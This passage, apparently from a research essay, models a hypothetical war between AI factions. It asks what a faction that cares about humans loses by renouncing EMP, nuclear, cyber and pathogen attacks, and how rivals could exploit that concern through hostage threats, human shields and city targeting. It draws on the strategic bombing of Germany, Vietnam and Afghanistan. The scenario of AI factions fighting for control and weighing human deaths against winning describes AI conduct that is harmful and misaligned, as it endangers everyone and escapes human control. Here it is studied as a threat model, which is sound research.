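The deaths that deter a human government would deter an AI faction only as far as it had residual concern for humans, or feared how governments with nuclear weapons would respond. It would have the same doubts about whether the pulse would work, and more reason than any human army to worry about its own equipment, because it depends completely on electronics. Graham testified in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009) that a pulse does less harm to an adversary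 that depends less on electronics.

### What a faction gives up by renouncing it

Suppose two equal factions each have the weapon, and one renounces it. A pulse disables a share *v* of the target's machines and a share *w* of the user's own. If the other faction uses its weapon, the restrained one is left with 1 − *v* of its strength and the user with 1 − *w*. The restrained faction's handicap is then

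h = (v − w) / (1 − w)

Renouncing electromagnetic pulse weapons does not handicap a faction if its machines share buildings and power lines with the enemy's, because a pulse would damage both sides equally. This could easily happen early in a war, with both sides running on existing data centres. If a pulse would damage its user more than its target, the faction that renounces it is better off. Renouncing it weakens a faction most when each side has its own territory and neither has shielded its machines.

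Shielding would reduce the handicap over time. The commission estimated in 2004 that designing protection into new equipment adds 1–3% to its price, while adding it to old equipment could be ten times as expensive. A faction that was expanding quickly could therefore protect most of its machines by building new ones with shielding. The table assumes that a pulse would disable 40% of an unshielded force (an invented figure), that all new machines are immune, and that each faction's stock of machines doubles yearly. The chances of winning again use *m* = 3.42.

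| Years of expansion | Machines still unshielded | Handicap if the user loses nothing | Chance of winning | Handicap if the user loses half the share its target does | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 15% | 25% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 32% | 11% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 41% | 5% | 45% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5% | 46% | 2.6% | 48% |

Shielding would be imperfect in practice, and the commission stressed that it works only if operators keep testing and maintaining it. Machines also need power, and the commission thought it impractical to protect a whole national grid. A factory powered by solar panels beside it would be less vulnerable because its short cables would pick up little of E3, though the panels' electronics would still need shielding from E1.

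The restrained faction would still have to shield itself against any weapon it had renounced, since its rivals might use it. A rival that knew about the renunciation and had no other enemies could go without shielding. If shielding took 1–3% of the restrained faction's strength, its chance of winning would fall by about one to two and a half percentage points. It could avoid this loss by keeping its decision secret.

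A faction with only modest concern for human lives would not accept even the smallest handicap in the table. If it just met Greenblatt's threshold for large concern and valued each life equally, it would give up at most about one chance in 27,000 of winning the war to prevent 300 million deaths, a handicap of roughly 0.004%. It would probably renounce the pulse only if the weapon hurt its own side about as much as its rival's, or if it had a better use for the warhead. A faction that cared hundreds of times as much could accept the handicaps of a few percent that remain once both sides have shielded most of their machines.

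The effects in space are another reason to hold back. Starfish Prime left radiation trapped around the Earth that crippled several satellites in the following months. A faction that was moving its industry into orbit could harm its own prospects there, along with everyone else's.

### Other weapons

The weapons a faction might use differ in how far they harm machines, people or both.

| Weapon | Effect on machines | Effect on people |
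|---|---|---|
| Precision strikes | Destroy chosen targets | Kill those nearby or dependent on the target |
| Cyberattacks | Disable software and sometimes equipment | Harm people who rely on the systems that fail |
| HEMP | Damages grids and perhaps unshielded electronics | Could kill very many through loss of power |
| Nuclear strikes | Destroy even strongly protected targets | Kill through blast, fire and radiation, and perhaps famine |
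| Pathogens | None | Cause illness and death |

A faction that wanted to spare people would rely heavily on precision strikes, and would have to give up only those that endangered many people. It would lose little by this if most of the rival's machines were in deserts or industrial zones. Suppose a tenth of the targets are close to homes, and each of these takes twice as many missiles to destroy safely. The same stock of missiles then destroys about 9% fewer targets. If unrestricted strikes would have removed 20% of the rival's strength, the handicap is 2.2%. The handicap would be much larger if most of the targets were in cities, or if there were no safer way to attack them.

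Cyberattacks can be very selective. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had spread to about 100,000 computers by 2010, but it physically damaged only the equipment it was designed to attack. By contrast, NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread far beyond that country and disrupted shipping, factories and some American hospitals. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

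A faction that knows which computers its rival uses loses little by sparing the rest. It would lose much more if copies of the rival were hiding on ordinary computers all over the world, because eliminating them quickly might mean disabling machines that hospitals and waterworks need.

An AI faction would find nuclear weapons hardest to give up when its targets were data centres buried too deep for conventional bombs. The number of deaths would depend greatly on the target. A strike on an isolated bunker might kill few people immediately, though fallout could reach towns downwind. Strikes that set cities on fire could do far wider harm by sending soot into the upper atmosphere, where it might block sunlight for years and reduce harvests worldwide.

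Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between India and Pakistan could leave between 255 million and 2.5 billion people without food by the end of the second year, depending on how much soot the fires produced. For a war between the United States and Russia, they estimated more than 5 billion. They assumed that countries would stop trading food. In an earlier simulation by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a war between India and Pakistan put too little soot high in the atmosphere to change the climate much. Critics, including one of Xia's co-authors, objected that the simulation gave the fires far too little fuel. The size of the famine is therefore very uncertain, but a famine as large as the higher estimates would break any commitment to keep most people alive.

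A faction could keep its nuclear weapons for isolated targets and renounce only attacks that would set cities on fire. This would be a real sacrifice only until its rival moved its most important factories and computers out of cities. Soot from the fires would also block sunlight from both sides' solar panels, so a faction that ran on solar power would have reason to avoid large fires even if it didn't care about people. A faction that ran on coal or nuclear power might gain from them. If many factions were at war, one faction's restraint might not prevent a famine, because the soot from the others' fires would add up.

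Pathogens don't harm machines. Like other ways of killing a rival's workers, they help win a war only while the rival depends on human labour. Disease could also spread to the attacker's own workers. If the attacker depended on human labour as much as its rival did and lost the same share of its workers, it would gain no advantage.

A faction would give up the most by renouncing pathogens if it had already replaced its human workers and its rival had not. Once both sides had automated, it would give up almost nothing, unless it meant to use disease to threaten people its rival wanted to keep alive.

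## People as hostages

The power to kill people may remain useful even after both sides have automated. If a rival knows that a faction cares whether people survive, the rival can demand concessions in exchange for sparing them, or use them to shield its machines. Caring about people could therefore put a faction at a disadvantage even if people used no resources.

### Copying a rival

In principle, a faction that cares about people could fight exactly as its rivals do and use what it wins differently afterwards. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) proposed a version of this idea for humans who have AI systems on their side. He supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would give them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning power they can later use for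 whatever they want.

The idea works best when one side's loss is always the other's gain. It can fail when one side has something to lose that the other doesn't care about, and three of the failures Christiano listed apply to a faction with residual concern:

- **Human fragility:** people have to stay alive throughout the struggle, and the side that wants them alive has to allow for that.
- **Value-sensitive bargaining:** one side can threaten to destroy what the other values, for instance by threatening extinction, and the resulting deals are hard to predict.
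- **Recklessness:** a side that doesn't mind extinction can run risks that its opponent won't.

Christiano also said that machines' dependence on complex infrastructure may be a greater weakness than human fragility. People have found food, water and warmth almost everywhere for thousands of years, while a robot needs chips from a few very complicated factories. A rival might therefore do more damage by attacking those factories than by attacking people. Every faction has to defend its factories anyway, but air defences around a chip plant don't protect a city on another continent.

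Wei Dai, arguing with Christiano under the post, doubted that humans could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. This is less of a problem for an AI faction, which would understand the rival's strategy but be unwilling to kill the people.

### Threats, shields and forced protection

The simplest way for a rival to exploit a faction's concern for people is to threaten to kill them unless the faction gives up a mine, a region or a share of the eventual winnings. If the faction yields, nobody dies and the rival has used few resources.

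A rival could also place its machines among people, so that any attack on them would kill bystanders. The faction must then leave those machines alone or destroy them in a way that uses more resources. GCSP's *Addressing the use of human shield* notes that holding back can take extra effort from human armies, expose their troops to greater risk and seriously hamper the mission. But a shield works only while the people in it are alive, so a rival with no concern for anyone might feed a city that it would otherwise have let starve, though the inhabitants would be living beside the faction's main targets.

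Finally, a rival could attack people, or just prepare to, so that the faction moves forces away from the front to protect them. Protecting people can take far more resources than threatening them. Suppose each side's forces are worth a million units, the rival spends 100 units on 100 missiles, and the faction wants to protect 500 cities. Stopping one missile takes two interceptors at one unit each, and interceptors can't get from one city to another in time. Since the rival could fire every missile at a single city, each city needs 200 interceptors. That is 100,000 interceptors in all, worth a tenth of the faction's forces.

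The faction has spent a thousand times as much as its rival. It now has a handicap of 10%, which at *m* = 3.42 reduces its chance of winning from 50% to 41%. The rival hasn't fired any of its missiles and can still use them all against factories. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance comes mostly from the number of cities. Even if interceptors were half the price and one were enough to stop a missile, the faction would spend 250 times as much as its rival.

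The AI faction has options that take fewer resources. It could try to destroy the missiles before launch, which it would probably want to do anyway. It could also defend only the 50 largest cities, which would be a handicap of 1% but would leave most people exposed. If its own factories were in those cities, the interceptors would also protect the factories.

Defending all 500 cities would lower a faction's chance of winning by nine percentage points, so it would make sense only for a faction that cared a great deal about human lives. A faction at Greenblatt's threshold for large concern would give up only about a ninetieth of that to save everyone. It would leave the cities undefended, and a rival that knew this would have no reason to point missiles at them.

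### When a threat works

A threat works only if the rival knows about the concern, the concern is strong enough to change the faction's decisions, and the rival expects to gain concessions. Suppose a faction would give up a share *v* of the prize to save all of humanity, and the rival threatens a fraction *f* of all people. If the faction refuses, the rival kills them with probability *a*. If it yields, the rival kills them anyway with probability *b*. The largest loss in its chance of winning that the faction should accept is

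c = v × f × (a − b)

Suppose the 100 missiles could kill 80 million people, or 1% of humanity, and *a* is 50% and *b* is 20%. At Greenblatt's threshold, *v* is 0.001, and the faction would give up at most 0.0003 of a percentage point. At *m* = 3.42, building the missiles lowers the rival's chance by about 0.009 of a point, roughly thirty times what the rival could gain. Against a faction with a *v* of 0.1, the rival could use the same missiles to win a concession more than three times as large as the chance it lost by building them.

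A rival that already had the missiles could make the threat with almost no extra effort, so even faint concern for people would be worth exploiting. But the faction would lose very little, because it would never concede more than people's safety was worth to it. Very weak concern would therefore do the faction little harm, and for the same reason it would give people very little protection.

The limit applies to one demand at a time, so a faction that treated every threat as the last could concede repeatedly. If it expected more threats, it would see that conceding gained it less safety, which raises *b* and lowers how much it should concede.

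The rival also has to seem willing to carry out the threat. Once the faction has refused, firing at a city uses up missiles that could have hit a factory. A human blackmailer might then back down, but an AI might be able to commit itself in advance. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests that it could hand the decision to a subordinate system with instructions that others can inspect. Such commitments could also cause a disaster. In one of his examples, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource before either can see that the other has done so. If the penalty for refusing were the destruction of cities, the cities would be destroyed even though neither side wanted that.

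### What human shields have deterred

A model by Humphreys (2026), in *Human shields*, describes how much shielding to expect. Rebels choose what share of their fighters to hide among civilians, and a state decides whether to attack. If everyone knows how much the state minds killing civilians, it attacks only when the share in hiding exceeds

θ / k

where *θ* is the state's concern and *k* is roughly the chance that a full attack kills a fighter hiding there. The rebels hide exactly that share, or everyone if the ratio is above 1. If *θ* is 0.2 and *k* is 0.5, they hide 40% of their fighters. If the state's concern doubles, they hide 80%.

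The more the state cares about civilians, therefore, the more the rebels use them as shields. No civilians die in this version of the model, because the rebels stop just short of provoking an attack. Civilians die when the rebels are unsure how much the state cares and sometimes provoke an attack by mistake. The result depends on simple assumptions about how the state weighs deaths. If the state minds the first few deaths much less than later ones, it sometimes attacks even when everyone is fully informed. Humphreys has not yet tested the model against real wars.

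The evidence from Gaza fits the idea that shielding depends on the attacker's concern, though it comes from disputed cases. *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) describes video clips Israel released from the war of 2008–09. According to the essay, they show Hamas putting civilians on the roofs of suspected arms stores and Israel holding back each time. An army choosing its own footage will naturally pick the attacks it called off, so the clips can't show how often shielding worked. The essay concludes that shielding can protect minor targets, such as an arms store or a single militant, but not a missile launcher that is about to fire.

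Even minor targets lost much of that protection after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. Israel gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike a wide range of targets even if up to 20 civilians might die, according to a New York Times investigation described in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). The targets included fairly low-level Hamas members, according to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in wars, documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Country News reports that the Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules but said its forces had consistently acted within the law.

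Observers also disagree about how much of the shielding in Gaza was deliberate. The Middle East Institute points out that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International investigated the allegation in earlier wars and found no evidence of deliberate shielding by Hamas. For deterrence, though, the presence of people near the targets matters more than whether anyone put them there. The number of bystanders needed to stop an attack seems to have risen within hours because the attacker became willing to accept more harm to them.

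Even a very large number of human shields may not prevent an attack if the target is important. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) gives an illustrative case in which an armed group holds a city, and the assault goes ahead even though estimates of the number of civilians being used as shields rise to a hundred thousand.

Shields work on human armies partly because the public dislikes civilian deaths. Johns and Davies (2019), in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, found this dislike in survey experiments in the United States and Britain. In an American experiment summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, people preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians even when those strikes were less likely to succeed. But the dislike varies with what people know about the victim. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch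 (2021), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, asked whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if a bystander would also die. More than twice as many people said yes when they didn't know who the bystander was as when they knew it was an innocent civilian.

It also matters whose lives are at stake. *A Chink in the Armor* cites a UN report that Syrian troops travelling by bus to raid a village made children from that village stand at the windows. The people most likely to shoot at the bus were the children's families and neighbours. A rival AI that wanted shields would look for the people its enemy cared about most.

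Suppose a faction values every life equally, and its rival's strength is spread evenly over 100,000 data centres, each surrounded by people who would die if the data centre were destroyed. At *m* = 3.42, destroying one data centre raises the faction's chance of winning by about 1 in 117,000. A faction that would give up a tenth of the prize to save humanity would spare a data centre if the crowd around it numbered about 700,000 or more. All eight billion people could then shield about 12,000 data centres, or 12% of the rival's strength. Against a faction at Greenblatt's threshold, each crowd would have to number nearly 70 million. All of humanity could then shield fewer than 120 data centres, too few to make taking hostages worthwhile for the rival.

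### Refusal, secrecy and retaliation

A faction could commit to never giving in. If its rivals believed this, they would gain nothing by making threats. *Research priorities for preventing threats* raises the related idea of making it impossible to hand over resources under extortion. That might work for money, but a faction at war can also concede by retreating or by not firing, and it can't easily make those impossible.

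The main objection to refusing a hostage-taker's demands is that people die whenever the refusal fails to deter the rival. The rival may have locked in its threat before it learned of the refusal. It may also kill people to discourage commitments to refuse, a danger Baumann raises in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Attacking despite human shields is worse, because the faction has to kill the bystanders itself.

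Hiding its concern would avoid this, but the faction's targeting would probably reveal it. If the faction spared waterworks for six months while its rivals did not, everyone would see what it cared about. Baumann also suggests that advanced AI systems might run faithful simulations of one another, which would make bluffing difficult. Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. People have no reason to side with a faction that seems as dangerous to them as any other, and in Humphreys' model, civilians die because of uncertainty about the attacker's concern.

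Threatening to retaliate for hostage-taking works only if the rival has something it fears losing. Nuclear deterrence between states works by threatening the other side's population, but a rival AI may have no population that it cares about. The faction could threaten the rival's machines, but it is presumably attacking those already. It would need to have held back some kind of attack, such as strikes on satellites, that the rival feared more than it valued the hostages. Both sides are likely to have less left to threaten as the war grows longer and more desperate.

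### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives the rival something harmless to threaten. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in 2017. Baumann's example is an agent that makes itself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A blackmailer who would have threatened to kill someone can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If the agent refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, nobody is killed.

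The agent has to take this threat exactly as seriously as the original one. Current AI systems can learn to do something similar. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a language model's user. In each, the blackmailer could either pay to harm the user or burn the same amount of money. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

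Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Further training on examples worked best, closely followed by a procedure with three prompts. In the first, the model checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. In the second, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and in the third, it made a decision after seeing only the rewritten version. This procedure also had the fewest side effects. When burning money came up without any threat, the procedure changed the model's choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for further training.

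The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and let them only give in or refuse. They also didn't test whether a blackmailer would believe in the new goal and switch to threatening it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* argues that convincing a blackmailer is difficult because we judge what others want largely by what they do. An agent that wastes no effort on preventing platinum spheres gives little sign of caring about them. It could prove that it cares by spending resources on prevention or by letting others inspect how it works, but a faction at war would be reluctant to allow inspection.

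The rival will also threaten whatever exerts the most pressure for the resources required, and it may know better than the faction what each threat would require. If it has missiles within range of a city and no platinum, it will threaten the city. The faction could make the substitute a more tempting target, but that would invite more extortion. With several factions, the substitute may fail even if each faction has made its own as tempting as it should be. If three factions care about people, one threat against a city puts pressure on all three, while a threat against one faction's sphere puts pressure only on that faction.

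Timing could also rule out surrogate goals. DiGiovanni thinks they may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. He gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The AI would also be unable to get approval if the war only cut it off from its developers, and in that case there would still be people to save.

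Even a surrogate goal that worked perfectly wouldn't remove the faction's handicap. The faction would give up as much territory to prevent a sphere as it would have to save a city, which would strengthen the rival just as much. People would be safer from failed threats, but the faction would be no more likely to win.

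## What human wars show about the price of restraint

Most of the handicaps worked out so far rest on invented figures for the damage that raids, pulses and missiles would do. Human armies have given up targets and weapons to spare civilians, so their wars should provide some real figures. If restraint seriously weakened an army, armies that practised it should have lost more often than similar armies that didn't. But similar armies are hard to find, because an army's treatment of civilians depends partly on how the war is going.

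### Who attacks civilians

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) gives two reasons why states have so often attacked civilians despite the rules against it. A state in a long war of attrition may become desperate to win and to save lives on its own side. A state that wants to annex territory may see the people living there as a threat and try to remove them, as he explains in his later book, *Targeting Civilians in War*. The book's data cover all wars between states from 1816 to 2003, according to a Carnegie Council review. He counts both deliberate attacks on civilians and strategies that fail to distinguish them from soldiers.

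These motives make victory rates misleading. Suppose armies attack civilians only when their chance of winning has fallen to 30%, and doing so raises it to 40%. Armies that are doing better leave civilians alone and win 60% of the time. Comparing the two groups would suggest that attacking civilians backfires, even though it raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points. Wars of annexation could mislead in the opposite direction, since a state strong enough to attempt a conquest might well have won without attacking civilians.

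Cochran and Downes (2010), in *It's a Crime, but Is It a Blunder?*, study how attacking civilians affected victory over the same two centuries. They separate coercive attacks, meant to make a government surrender, from eliminationist ones, meant to remove a group of people. The distinction helps to tell desperate states from conquering ones, but it can't fully solve the problem, because we would still need to know how a desperate army would have fared if it had held back.

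We may learn more from when states attack civilians than from how often they win after doing so. Downes finds that states became more likely to treat civilians as legitimate targets when the war was going worse for them, and that democracies were especially likely to do this when desperate. In the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, American-led forces killed civilians but did not aim to. Downes attributes this restraint to quick, decisive victories over much weaker enemies. That fits the contest formula, in which a small handicap barely matters to a side that is far ahead. In the formula, it also barely matters to a side that is far behind, but human states in that position have often stopped holding back.

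Treaties don't seem to have done much to protect civilians in war. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) analysed all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians. The analysis could have missed a modest effect because it covered only some dozens of wars, and the treaties may have influenced states that never signed. It also didn't measure how much military strength states lose by keeping promises of restraint.

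### Bombing Germany by day and by night

The air war over Germany allows a more direct comparison, because two Allied air forces attacked the same country using different methods. The main evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, whose team of more than a thousand civilians and servicemen inspected German plants, seized records and interrogated officials. *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (Air University Press, 1987) reprints its summary report of September 1945.

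In 1940 Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) tried daylight raids on industrial targets, but abandoned them because it lost too many aircraft. It then went after oil, aluminium and aircraft plants at night, but the crews couldn't find them often enough. Cities were much easier to find in the dark, and the RAF turned to attacking whole cities, known as area bombing, at least partly because it couldn't bomb precisely.

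For most of the war, the city raids did little to reduce German arms production. The Survey studied ten cities in detail and found that output dropped moderately after a raid and largely recovered within a few weeks. Factories usually stood on the outskirts, where they suffered less damage. Total German war production kept rising. Much heavier raids did disrupt industry from the autumn of 1944, but Germany had so many other problems by then that the Survey could not isolate the raids' effect.

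The raids lowered morale without producing a revolt. The Survey thought most Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender, but they mostly kept going to work. The best evidence for area bombing is the attack on Hamburg in the summer of 1943, which destroyed about a third of the city's houses. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. No later raid caused the same shock. The Survey estimated that Allied bombing of all kinds killed some 300,000 German civilians, and most later estimates are higher.

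American bombers flew by day so that their crews could see particular factories. The aim was to damage German industry efficiently, and sparing civilians was at most a small side benefit. Only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, and the rest landed on neighbouring plants, built-up areas or open fields.

Flying by day was extremely dangerous at first. In August 1943, 200 bombers attacked the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt, and 36 did not return. In October, 228 went back without fighter escort for the last part of the journey, and 62 (27%) were lost. A force that lost that share on every mission and had no replacements would have about 4% of its aircraft left after ten missions. The Americans suspended such raids, and the Germans used the pause to disperse the industry. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on ball bearings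 had any measurable effect on essential war production.

Long-range escort fighters arrived in numbers early in 1944 and soon broke the German fighter force. In May the bombers began a campaign against the plants that made synthetic oil. The plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Early in 1945, the Germans massed 1,200 tanks to stop the Russians at the Vistula, but the tanks ran out of fuel. It took 6,552 bomber sorties to hold the largest plant, Leuna, to an average of 9% of capacity, because the Germans kept restarting it.

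Bombing precise targets in Germany was close to ruinous in October 1943, but by the following summer it was probably the most effective use of the bombers, mainly because of escorts and a larger force. This suggests that how much an AI faction would lose by substituting a more selective attack could change greatly during a single war, perhaps within months.

We can't tell from the total losses which method was more dangerous. The United States lost 79,265 men in air action and Britain 79,281, but these figures include fighter crews, and Britain had been fighting for much longer. The Survey was an American body and its conclusions favoured the American method, although it was blunt about the failure at Schweinfurt. It judged the air war as a whole a success, as the title of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Was Decisive* (2009) reflects, but warned against assuming that what had worked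 in Europe would work elsewhere.

### A rounding error in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, rounding in a computer program created something close to an experiment. The program combined answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded the score to a whole number before printing it, so a hamlet at 3.49 was printed as a 3 and one at 3.51 as a 4. American planners used the printed score as one of several guides to where to send bombers each week.

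Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, compared hamlets just above and just below these cut-offs. The hamlets were similar before scoring, but aircraft were significantly more likely to bomb those just below. The scores did not seem to guide ground troops or other resources, so the bombing probably caused later differences. As a check, Dell and Querubin examined a 1969 pilot in which the computer calculated scores that nobody circulated, and found no effect.

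Bombing strengthened the insurgents. Going from no bombing to the average amount made a village 27 percentage points more likely to have a guerrilla squad, compared with a sample average of 38%. The same increase raised the chance of an insurgent attack by 9 points and lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Bombing also worsened a hamlet's security score for the next quarter, which made further bombing more likely.

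Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets along the boundary between a region run by the US Marines and one run by the Army. The Marines stationed soldiers in communities and paid for development, while the Army relied on firepower. Insurgents attacked less on the Marines' side, and people there thought better of the United States. Other differences between the two services might explain part of these results.

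The rounding method is more convincing, but it mainly covers hamlets whose bombing depended on a marginal score. It provides little evidence about attacks on obvious enemy bases, and it measures local outcomes, not victory in the war. Most research finds that indiscriminate violence increases resistance, but there are exceptions. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya, where Russian soldiers, often drunk, shelled villages more or less at random. Insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell substantially.

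### Courageous restraint in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ordered his troops to limit air strikes and other heavy fire where civilians were at risk. He acknowledged that this could put the troops themselves in more danger. The policy became known as courageous restraint. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) reports that his forces had been killing or wounding about 0.04 civilians per combat incident, and that the rate fell to 0.02. Insurgents killed or wounded about 0.15 per incident throughout.

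For the two sides combined, civilian harm per incident fell only from 0.19 to 0.17, about a tenth. If restraint had led to 12% more incidents, it would have saved nobody overall. Felter and Shapiro acknowledge that the restrictions also protected the Taliban, and that this probably contributed to a large rise in total civilian deaths that year. An AI faction that held back while its rivals did not could face the same problem, especially if holding back prolonged the war.

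American commanders used a similar argument against the Islamic State. In March 2017 General Stephen Townsend said the best way to end the suffering in Mosul and Raqqa was to win there quickly. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) describes this as a shift from protecting individual civilians towards saving many by moving faster. The argument holds only if heavier attacks shorten the war and thereby save more people than they kill.

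Restraint helped armed forces mostly through how civilians responded. In Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks, and to 1.6 fewer tips from the public across the province over the next week. A study in Afghanistan found that attacks stayed higher for fourteen weeks after such incidents. In one Afghan district, a crowd angered by a false rumour threw bricks at US Marines and concussed several of them, but none of the Marines escalated. In the following months, their battalion was among the most successful at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

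The losses from restraint are harder to count. In one case, a platoon of US Army Rangers came under fire from a thick-walled building, and one of them was seriously wounded. They asked for a missile strike, but their superiors refused and told them to withdraw. Such cases show that restraint sometimes let armed enemies escape, but Felter and Shapiro give no total for the soldiers who died or the fighters who got away because of it.

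Their evidence on the policy itself is also only a before-and-after comparison. Civilian casualties per incident began falling in late May, when commanders started to emphasise the problem, but other things also changed that year. Felter had led the military team that explained the commander's approach to the troops, so he was not a detached observer. The findings may still be right, but the rounding study from Vietnam is stronger evidence that harming civilians can backfire.

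### Costs that the benefits hide

An army that shows restraint immediately loses soldiers, time or chances to attack targets. The benefits come later, when civilians provide information, fewer of them join the enemy, and allies remain willing to help. The advocacy group Human Rights First (2019) argues that harm to civilians can impede help from allies. Allies can also dislike restraint. Some Afghan units resented it when American forces withheld firepower the units had relied on.

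Studies of insurgencies mostly measure the net effect of restraint, after these benefits have offset some or all of the disadvantages. An AI faction may face the disadvantages without these benefits. Suppose restraint reduces an army's effectiveness by 5%, and information from civilians adds the same amount back. A researcher might reasonably report that restraint did not weaken the army. If civilians can give a machine army only a tenth as much useful information, it is left with a 4.5% handicap. At *m* = 3.42, that reduces its chance of beating an otherwise equal rival from 50% to 46%.

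Felter and Shapiro make a similar distinction between human wars. In a conventional war between states, they say, civilian casualties do little to stop an army from massing firepower, taking ground and winning. According to War on the Rocks, some American critics go further and argue that protecting civilians beyond the legal minimum would make troops hesitate, get soldiers killed and weaken the dominance needed to win a large war. The article rejects their conclusion, noting that large operations in crowded cities increase the danger to civilians. Both points can be true. A war between AI factions would probably resemble a large conventional war more than the war in Afghanistan.

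### What carries over to AI factions

Much of the strategic case for restraint depends on people being able to help or hurt the armies around them. That would hold for AI factions only while they still needed human workers. After that, angering people would no longer strengthen the enemy, because villagers who became guerrillas after a bombing couldn't supply it with data centres. The findings from Vietnam and Afghanistan would then give a faction almost no military reason to hold back.

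The same change would remove most of the motive for attacking people deliberately. Bombing a city to break morale would be pointless if the rival's forces have no morale and its leaders don't care about the inhabitants. A faction seizing territory would have little reason to drive out people who couldn't resist it. It could still have reason to take hostages or to target people able to build a competing AI, but a faction with no concern for people would usually lack the hatred or fear that has led human armies to massacre civilians.

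People would still die in attacks aimed at other targets. In the Second World War, the American bombs that fell on built-up areas of Germany were often aimed at factories. Better weapons would reduce the deaths from missed shots but not those from blackouts. A faction that no longer needed people's goodwill would have no military reason to take either kind of death into account.

Restraint might also be easier for machines. Felter and Shapiro describe how hard it was to persuade frightened soldiers to hold their fire for a benefit they might never see. A faction could give every machine the same rule, and no family would grieve for a machine lost because of it. But the faction would still have one fewer machine. The losses at Schweinfurt would have weakened an air force of drones too, because it would have had fewer aircraft for the next mission.

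The evidence from Germany applies better to an AI faction than the evidence from insurgencies, because the oil raids worked by depriving tanks and aircraft of fuel and didn't depend on how civilians reacted. Chip plants could be a similar bottleneck for machines. A faction that can find such targets and reach them without heavy losses would give up little military advantage through restraint. Otherwise, it may face the same choice as the RAF in 1940.

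Desperation would probably also make an AI faction more likely to attack people, at least in part as it does human armies. The faction could become desperate to win even if its machines were replaceable and it had no need to attack people to save its soldiers' lives. Its conduct while comfortably ahead would therefore be a poor guide to what it would do after losing its lead.

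## Whether competition would punish restraint

A faction that is losing because it spares people might stop sparing them, and its rivals might destroy it if it refuses to stop. Either way, a long struggle could leave no faction that holds back, however many cared about people at the start. This argument has four premises:

1. Sparing people handicaps a faction.
2. Its rivals are about as strong as it is.
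3. The contest is decisive, or it has many rounds.
4. No agreement makes the rivals hold back as well.

If all four premises are true, factions that spare people will tend to lose to factions that don't. Even a small handicap could matter until both sides have shielded their machines and built their own power stations. After that, the handicap might be close to zero, which would make the first premise false and the argument fail.

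### Small losses over many rounds

A handicap too small to decide one battle can decide a long series of them. Suppose that in every round of fighting or growth, restraint takes away a share *s* of a faction's size relative to its rival. After *n* rounds, the ratio of its size to its rival's is

(1 − s)^n

times what it was at the start. With *s* at 1%, the faction has 37% of its starting ratio after 100 rounds. Two factions that began as equals would then hold 27% and 73% of their combined strength, and a faction that began twice as strong as its rival would lose its lead after 69 rounds. With *s* at 0.1%, the faction would still have 90% of its starting ratio after 100 rounds.

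The rounds would have to be short, such as battles or new versions of a faction's software. Doublings of its economy would be too few, because 44 doublings of today's energy use would take the sun's entire output. A faction that lost 1% with each of those doublings would still have 64% of its starting ratio at the end.

Luck also slows selection. Suppose two factions start out equal, and chance moves the ratio between them up or down by about 20% each round. The one with a 1% disadvantage still has a 31% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds, though only 6% after 1,000. The total effect of a shrinking handicap may also stay small. If the handicap starts at 10% and halves every round, as it roughly might while both sides replace their old machines with shielded ones, the restrained faction keeps 81% of its starting ratio however long the contest lasts.

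### Natural selection among AI systems

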